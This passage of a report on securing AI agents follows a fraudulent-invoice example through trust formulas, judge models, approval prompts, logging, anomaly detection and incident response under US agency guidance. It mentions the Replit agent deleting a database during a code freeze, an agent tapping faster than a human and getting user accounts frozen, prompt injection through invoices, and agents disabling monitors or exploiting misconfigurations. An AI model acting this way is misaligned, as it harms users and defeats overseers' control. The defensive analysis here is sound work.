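SMR stands for safety margin ratio. $T_B$ is trust in what the agent believes, and it falls if the information has a doubtful source, the model's confidence is low, or repeated reasoning gives contradictory answers. $T_I$ is trust in the tool and in what it may return. The risk $R_P$ is the largest of three scores, which measure how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects could spread.

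The system carries out the action if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, refuses if the ratio falls below a lower one, and asks the user if it is in between.

Shi and colleagues apply the rule to the Doubao AI Phone, a Chinese phone with a built-in agent. In December 2025, the agent reportedly got many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen by tapping the screen faster than a human could to buy scarce tickets. Shi and colleagues set $T_B$ at 1.0, the two parts of $T_I$ at 0.9 and 0.2, and the risk at 0.9. These values give a ratio of 0.2, far below the required 1.2.

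However, even if the agent had tapped at normal speed and scored a perfect 1 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be only 1.0. That is still below 1.2, so the agent could never have bought a ticket on its own. The 0.2 is also an odd choice, because that score is meant to measure the safety of a tool's output, not the speed of the agent's taps. The rule may be sensible, but its results depend on numbers that someone has to choose.

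More seriously, it can't distinguish an honest payment of the invoice from a fraudulent one. Suppose the assistant's information has a trust score of 0.5 because some of it came from an outside source, every other trust score is 1, and a payment has a risk of 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.56 whether the assistant pays the supplier's real account or the fraudster's, because the invoice is in its context either way. Conflicting account numbers might lower the consistency score, but they would lower it for both payments. A threshold low enough to permit the honest payment would also permit the fraudulent one.

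The formula could help decide when an agent needs closer supervision, for example after it has read a web page. A checker needs the source of the account number to tell the two payments apart.

### When the judge reads the invoice too

A common objection to model-based judges is that they can be deceived in the same way as the agent, a problem Wang and colleagues call a circular dependency. Microsoft's monitor for completed runs reads the tools' outputs, which would include the text of the invoice. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat the fraudster's claims. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors.

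Xiang and colleagues accept the danger but think agents will need model-based judgements anyway, because fixed rules can't cover every situation. One of their examples is CaMeL's payment rule, which requires the payee to come from the user's request. If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill, not the request. If the user asks to repay Joe for some flowers, the rule protects the payee but not the amount, which the agent might take from a malicious web page.

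Their answer is to restrict what the judge reads and what it may decide. Instead of the invoice, the judge could receive a short record produced by ordinary software:

```
requested action:   payment of 1840.00
amount from:        employee's request
account from:       invoice file
register account:   different
```

The judge isn't given the invoice's wording, so neither a false claim that the supplier confirmed the change by phone nor a genuine explanation can affect its decision. An attacker could also try to influence the record. If the record included the payment reference, which comes from the invoice, the software should allow only a short string of letters and digits in that field. Xiang and colleagues warn that even a judge shielded from raw text can be misled if an attacker steers the agent's actions.

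Another option is to ask the judge, before it reads anything, to predict whether a source should contain instructions for the agent. A software library's "getting started" page should, but an invoice normally shouldn't. The agent then has to repeat any instructions it intends to follow, and software searches for the same words in the material the agent has read. If they came from the invoice, the software rejects them or asks the user.

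This method depends on the agent reporting its instructions faithfully, which Xiang and colleagues think models could learn to do. It may also miss the fraudster's line, "Our bank details have changed", because the line is a statement, not an instruction. An assistant that believes it might report only the employee's request to pay the invoice.

A model could also write a check for ordinary software to run. For example, before the agent opens a web page to find a company's quarterly revenue, the model might specify that the answer must be a number from one cell of a particular table. Text elsewhere on the page would then have no effect on the answer. For the invoice, the equivalent check would take the account only from the supplier's register entry.

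Limiting the judge's power is simplest when fixed rules already cover the worst outcomes. If the judge can refuse actions but can't permit anything the rules forbid, tricking it into approving an action leaves the company no worse off than having no judge. An attacker could still provoke the judge into blocking payment of genuine invoices.

This arrangement doesn't work when the agent needs new permissions to continue. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that tries to fetch last week's sales and finds that the service has moved to a new address. A person or a model has to approve the new address, and if a model approves it by mistake, data could be sent to the wrong place. A narrow record of the proposed change reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

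Wang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They cite research in which specialised judges were much less accurate on material unlike their training examples, and they argue that the most important security decisions are often the unusual ones. Xiang and colleagues want simple attacks to fail and successful ones to require more effort, but they don't guarantee protection. They point out that human assistants fall for phishing emails too. That may be good enough for judging the wording of an email to a supplier, but the company can check the account number against the register without a judge.

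### Asking the employee

A person who approves an action is also comparing it with its purpose. The employee may remember that the supplier phoned last week, or know that it never changes banks. If the request is to "summarize all urgent emails", only the user knows what counts as urgent, and Xiang and colleagues note that even a perfect model would have to ask.

Wang and colleagues found that most agent products ask for approval. They suggest that companies rely on people because current models aren't reliable enough, and that users may distrust a check they can't see, especially when it blocks legitimate work without an explanation.

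But, as Silverlock warned, people stop reading prompts when they see too many. If the assistant handles 40 invoices a day and makes four tool calls for each, asking about every call would mean 160 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless calls. Wang and colleagues say that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or outside request. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces the interruptions but leaves the agent with permissions that perhaps nobody will ever withdraw.

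Measured approval rates for agents are hard to find. The closest figure Wang and colleagues give comes from earlier research on web browsers, where they say users clicked through more than 90% of security warnings without reading them. This figure may not apply to payment requests, which differ from browser warnings. A high approval rate also wouldn't prove carelessness, because most requests should be approved. A better test would mix fraudulent payments with genuine ones and count how many of the fraudulent ones the employees caught.

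In August 2026, NIST warned about "consent fatigue" and compared it to attacks in which criminals with a stolen password send repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An agent that often asks for approval can train people to press "allow" in the same way, with no attacker involved. If an employee approves a payment without really considering it, the record still shows that she authorised it, but her approval is poor evidence of what she intended.

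Another risk can come from elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that someone could misuse it to request passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to approve a limited plan at the start. NIST mentions "flight plans" that companies are developing for this purpose, and @IT, a Japanese technology site, interprets the idea as setting the permitted range of actions beforehand and stopping the agent if it leaves that range. For the invoice, the employee might approve this plan:

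1. Open the supplier's invoice and look up its account in the register.
2. If the bank details match, make one payment of £1,840 to that account.
3. If they differ, stop and ask.

The employee makes one decision, and ordinary software compares each tool call with the plan. On most days, she would see a second request only when something was wrong, such as the fraudster's bank details, so she would have more reason to read it carefully. With 40 invoices a day, she would start with 40 approvals instead of 160. A plan that covered all the day's approved invoices would need only one approval.

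The plan has to be specific enough to limit the agent. If it had been only "pay the supplier's invoice", the employee's approval would have covered payment to either account. She also has to understand the plan, which is easier if it has three steps rather than thirty.

Some tasks can't be planned this precisely. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating why a service keeps crashing. It may discover only during the run that it needs a log from the live system, and the log may then lead it to other files. The developer could give advance approval for reading logs but require the agent to ask again before changing anything. Over time, the system might also learn which questions this developer wants to be asked, much as a new human assistant asks fewer questions over time.

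## What must be monitored, and what follows an alarm?

Suppose the fraudulent payment gets past every check. Three weeks later, the supplier writes to ask when the company will pay its invoice for £1,840. The company has to find out where the money went, why the assistant sent it there, and whether other payments went astray. It needs records from the original run, because the assistant might handle the same invoice correctly if run again.

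A system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. This is Tallam's paraphrase of a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called compromise recording in 1975.

### Six sources of records

| Source | What it records about the payment | Could the agent alter it? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated reasoning | Why the model says it chose the new account | Yes, because the model writes it | The company, or the firm that runs the model |
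| Agent software | The invoice text, each tool call and each result | Yes, if it can write to the log or run code beside it | The company |
| Host (the machine the agent runs on) | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Usually only with administrator rights | The company or its cloud provider |
| Network | Destination, time and volume of traffic | Not the record itself, but it may find a route that nobody monitors | The company |
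| Identity provider | Logins, consents, and tokens issued or revoked | Only with an administrator's credentials | The bank, which issued the token |
| Service | The request as it arrived and what the bank did | Not without breaking into the bank | The bank |

The model's stated reasoning is the quickest clue. If the model wrote "the supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account", an investigator knows where to look next. But this reasoning is only the model's own account, and it may become less useful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

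The agent software keeps the fullest record, since every document and tool result passes through it. If the assistant can run scripts on the same machine, a script might edit or delete that record. The company can avoid this by immediately sending each entry to a separate system for which the assistant has no credentials.

Agent software may log a whole script as the single action "run script". Host records show what happened inside it. *Tether* (2026), a monitoring system for agents, tracks which program started which, where files came from and what network calls the programs made. It then filters these low-level events into a form its rules can use.

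Network records contain much less. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that a network monitor detects an encrypted connection, often through a delivery network that unrelated services share, but can't identify the program that opened it. The monitor also misses laptops outside the company's network. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gives the example of AI activity lasting 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may have the traffic and still struggle to work out which agent produced it.

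The sources are most useful when compared. If the agent software logged a payment of £1,840 but the bank received a request for £18,400, something between them changed the amount, and neither log alone would show this.

### One entry for the payment

Tallam wants every decision to produce a structured record that an investigator can use, instead of a line in a general log. For this payment, the company's record might look like this:

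```
time:          2026-11-12 10:42:07
run and call:  run 7731, call 4
user:          finance employee 208
agent:         accounts assistant, model version 5
task:          pay invoice 5530 for 1840.00
grant:         token 8f2c, one payment, expires 10:50
policy:        supplier payments, version 11
tool call:     make payment, 1840.00, account ending 4471
account from:  invoice file in message 90217
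decision:      allowed by rule 6
effect:        bank accepted, reference PX-20417
```

The software should create the entry before it releases the call and fill in the last line when the bank replies. If no reply arrives, it should record the effect as "unknown" until someone checks with the bank, because recording "none" could lead to a second payment.

The entry shows that the money went to the wrong account because the account number came from the invoice file and version 11 of the policy allowed that. The company can then search for every payment made under version 11 whose account number came from an invoice. An ordinary payment list would not support that search because it records amounts and account numbers but not where the numbers came from.

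The log should also record refused calls. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends that organisations using agents for biology log refusals, human overrides, changes of plan and requests for more access. In the finance office, three refused payments to the same unknown account would suggest an attack in progress, even though no money had moved.

To make later changes detectable, the software can chain the entries together with a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different text:

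$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $\|$ joins it to the code before it. Altering entry 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every later code. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these codes or delete the last few entries, so the company should regularly copy the newest code to a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change. The chain proves only that nobody has edited the entries, not that they were true when the software wrote them.

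### When the bank has half the evidence

The bank's log contains the token, the amount, the account and the time, but not the invoice. The company has the invoice and the tool calls but can't find out whether the fraudster has already withdrawn the money. If the company rents its model, a third firm may hold the model's reasoning. An investigator has to match these records, which is easy if both the bank and the company store the token's unique number and hard if they have only the amount and an approximate time.

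Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records, and sometimes the means of repair, according to ExecutiveGov's account of a NIST workshop report. NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and announced the report on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, meaning AI. Participants recommended contracts with audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, and commitments to keep evidence.

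A company that waits until after a fraud to ask for records may find that its vendor has deleted them or has no duty to hand them over. The bank is in a weaker position because it has no contract with the company's model provider.

### What counts as normal

A behaviour baseline describes an agent's usual activity, based on past runs. Monitoring software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is large. The accounts assistant's baseline might be 30 to 50 payments a day, about four tool calls for each invoice, and a few emails.

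In January, the employee asks the assistant to send each of the company's 300 suppliers a statement of last year's payments. The assistant reads the ledger 300 times and sends 300 emails to outsiders in one afternoon. It has never done anything like this, and an assistant that was leaking the ledger could produce the same number of reads and emails. Only the assigned task distinguishes the two cases, so the monitor needs a record of the task as well as the activity.

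The fraudulent payment, by contrast, fits the baseline. It is a single payment of ordinary size, made just after the assistant opened an invoice. It goes to a new account, but so does the first payment to any new supplier.

The company could keep a separate baseline for each kind of task. That would work for invoices, where it has thousands of past runs, but not for the January statements, where it has none. A new model or new instructions may also shift the baseline without any attack.

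Help Net Security reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products. About half of the respondents' organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. Few chose an answer in between, so respondents may not all have understood the question in the same way.

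Canale and Soulis ran into a similar limit when they tried to find agents that employees had installed without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program communicating with a service that isn't an AI model. They ran 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads five times each on one workstation. Two rules based only on the structure of programs and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

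The test was small, and it looked for unapproved agents, not harmful actions. Detection also depended on timing. The detector found an intermittent agent in about one scan in three, and it could link some connections to a provider only during the one to five minutes that Windows stored the provider's name.

### Ten real alarms and ten thousand false ones

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Take a million tool calls, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector that catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

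$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true alarms} &= 0.99 \times 10 \approx 10\\
\text{false alarms} &= 0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000
\end{aligned}
$$

About one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes each, checking every alarm would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a person's working year. These rates are better than those of the monitors in Microsoft's comparison, which judged whole runs.

In one finance office with 160 calls a day, the employee would get one or two false alarms a day. At the same rate of harm, a harmful call would arrive about once every 625 working days, or two and a half years. By then she would have dismissed about a thousand false alarms, and she might well dismiss a real one too. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 100,000.

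Fixed rules that run before the detector can reduce the load. Suppose they refuse eight of the ten harmful calls, such as payments to accounts outside the supplier register, and clear 979,992 routine calls that need no judgement, such as looking up the named supplier's entry.

| | Every call goes to the detector | Fixed rules run first |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the detector judges | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
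| Harmful calls among them | 10 | 2 |
| True alarms | About 10 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 200 |

Now about one alarm in a hundred is real. Nearly all of the improvement comes from clearing the routine calls. If the rules had refused the eight harmful calls but sent everything else to the detector, there would still be 10,000 false alarms and only two real ones. But if a rule clears a harmful call by mistake, the detector never checks it.

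OpenAI uses a similar sequence for its own agents, with models in place of fixed rules. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a lightweight first screen, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, two further levels of automated investigation, and then human review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first screen looks for patterns in the model's internal activity and is deliberately set to allow some false alarms so that it misses less. The next model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

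OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the first screen passes. This is a useful but slow check on the screen. If events are sampled independently, the screen must miss 14 similar events before the chance of reviewing at least one exceeds 50%. For two kinds of internal work, including its most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the first screen and sends everything to the reviewing model.

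The chance that several detectors in a row all make a mistake is the product of their error rates only if their mistakes are independent. In that case, two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless calls would both flag only about 100 in a million. But two language models reading the same misleading invoice are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### From the alarm to the repair

If the alarm sounds before the payment leaves, the first step is to hold the payment. A mistaken hold delays the supplier only a little, so software can do this without asking anyone. Tallam lists six responses between allowing an action and refusing it: pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer the action until some condition is met, or roll back something already done. The software could modify the payment by substituting the account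 from the register, but it would then be paying from an invoice that somebody may have tampered with.

The hold has to be automatic because people are slow to respond. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. In the Abnormal AI survey, just over half of respondents said that investigating and fixing an anomaly of any kind typically took at least four hours. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds would make 1,440 calls in four hours.

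Next, the company revokes the assistant's credentials, which blocks new requests but does not recall a payment already sent to the bank. It should also replace any credential the assistant could have read. The assistant can read the finance office's mail, so if somebody once emailed a password, the company has to assume the assistant has it.

Then it stops the delegates, because the payments agent may still hold a valid token and a script that the assistant scheduled last week may run tonight. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that uses several tools and connected services. The workshop report identifies "authorization-scoped containment" as an area for more work. This means containing everything that acts under the agent's authority, wherever it runs. Other assistants that received the same invoice also need checking.

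A company can't easily work out these connections during an attack. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, told the workshop to catalogue agents' keys and service accounts beforehand. He also recommends a decision tree that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking its operations and the harm that doing nothing could cause. For the finance office, stopping the assistant for a day might delay 40 payments, which is far less disruptive than disabling the whole payment system on the day salaries are due.

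The fourth step is to preserve the records before anyone cleans up. A temporary sandbox normally deletes itself when the run ends, and restoring a database from backup overwrites the damaged copy an investigator would want to examine. The workshop report warns that an incident may be difficult to reproduce because an agent's output varies. The company should therefore keep the invoice exactly as the assistant received it, along with the versions of the model, instructions and policy in use.

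Repair comes last, and how much of it is possible depends on the effect:

| What the assistant did | What the company can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a supplier's register entry | Restore the old entry | Payments already made from the false entry |
| Deleted files | Restore them from a backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Paid the fraudster | Ask the bank to recover the money | The loss, if the fraudster has withdrawn it |
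| Emailed one supplier's prices to another | Ask the recipient to delete the message | What the recipient has read |

Changes are easiest to undo if they never left the sandbox. *Tether* runs agents in transactional sandboxes, which can keep or discard all of a run's changes together. This works for files, but a bank transfer or an email takes effect outside the sandbox, so the company would have to hold such actions until the run has passed its checks.

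### What the US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It builds on NIST's general guidance on security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues.

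The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures the operator relies on for human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

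Under this definition, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed. If the assistant paid the fraudster because it followed instructions in the invoice, the agencies would not treat the payment as the primary cause of a control incident. The payment could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST already defines to include violations of security policies. The Replit agent's deletion of the database seems to fit the new term much better, since nobody told the agent to delete it and a code freeze was in force.

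The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model goes beyond its instructions unprompted. It is less helpful when an alarm first sounds, because the company knows only that its assistant has tried to pay an unfamiliar account, and somebody has to read the invoice to find out whether an attacker was involved. The company should hold the payment and revoke the assistant's access before classifying the incident.

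Several practices assume that the agent will work against its own controls. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A summary in the National Law Review lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and operators should assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. Operators can also plant canaries, which are decoys that no agent has a proper reason to touch, such as a fake password file. If an agent opens one, the alarm is very unlikely to be false, so canaries avoid much of the base-rate problem.

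According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators' shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as harmful actions. Otherwise, disabling the monitor would be an agent's easiest way to avoid shutdown.

During the response, operators should keep rejected tool calls and tamper-resistant logs, pause similar agents, and have people verify the key facts. Models from a different family can cross-check the findings. Before restarting, operators should rebuild from versions they have verified and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The company could submit the recorded payment request to version 12 of its policy to see whether the policy refuses it. That tests only one account number and one invoice, so the company should also try variations.

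The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. CISA described the focus as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". A company that rents an agent to do its accounts cannot keep the model's weights or stop a training run, as a laboratory can. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had already published guidance in May for organisations that adopt agents.

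A Mitiga co-founder, writing in TechRadar, criticises the October document for leaving identity out of its monitoring layers. The document doesn't require records of OAuth grants and tokens, and he thinks it gives too little help to organisations harmed by an agent. The criticism is strong from the bank's point of view, because the bank has only its own service log and the record of which token made each request. Without the token record, it couldn't tell the assistant's payments from the employee's.

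The practices deal with identity elsewhere by telling operators to revoke any credentials the agent accessed, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. But a company can revoke the right credentials only if somebody has recorded which ones the agent used. The practices also ask operators to notify affected parties and send those parties' responders timelines and transcripts, which would give the bank the half of the evidence it lacks.

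Participants in the May workshop found that ordinary network, machine and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. They wanted to add "reasoning-layer telemetry", records of what happens inside the agent between receiving a document and making a call. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guidance, possibly with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans to review its guidance on managing logs. It has set no deadlines for either.

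### Eighty-four days

An affected organisation may learn about an incident long after it happens. In the 2026 case of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the unauthorised access reportedly happened on 18 June and was discovered in August, and OpenAI reportedly notified the government on 10 September. These dates are somewhat uncertain. The TechRadar article counts 84 days between the breach and the notice, which matches the first and last dates, but it is an opinion piece, not an official timeline.

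If the access was discovered in August, discovery took 44 to 74 days, and telling the government took another 10 to 40. Faster notification alone could therefore have cut the total delay by less than half.

A delay of that length affects how long a service should keep its records. If the bank deleted detailed logs after 30 days and heard about an incident on day 84, it would have nothing left to compare with the company's timeline and would have to accept the company's account of what the agent did.

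### The cost of keeping everything

Logging an agent can take a surprising amount of storage, because the software sends the model the whole context again at every step. Suppose a run has $n$ steps and each adds $k$ kilobytes. Saving the full context every time takes

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

kilobytes, while saving only what each step adds takes $kn$. For 50 steps of 10 kilobytes, that is 12,750 kilobytes against 500. The shorter log loses nothing as long as the software also records any point where it shortened or summarised the context.

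Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log of the accounts assistant contains suppliers' bank details, employees' messages and parts of the ledger. An engineer who is allowed to read the log but not the finance office's mail could read much of that mail in the log, and a thief could get all of this data by breaking into one system. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants recognised the tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the October practices with their retention schedules and data-minimisation duties before an incident.

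One option is to collect less data. Canale and Soulis's detector reads only local system information, never the content of files or conversations, and notifies employees when it finds an agent on their machine. This is enough to detect an agent, but it would not show why the accounts assistant paid the wrong account, because the detector does not read the invoice that contains the explanation.

The company could instead store a reference to each document, together with its hash. The hash shows whether the document has changed, but it can't be used to recover the original if someone deletes it. It also hides short values badly. An account number has eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, provided the key is not stored with the log.

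The company can also keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep the short entry for the £1,840 payment for several years, since the entry takes little space and contains little text. It could keep the full text of the run encrypted for six months, with access limited to investigators, then delete it unless someone has opened a case. Homeland Security Newswire likewise recommends limited retention and access controls for monitoring data. Six months would have covered an 84-day delay, but the company would be holding its suppliers' messages for all that time in case one turned out to matter.
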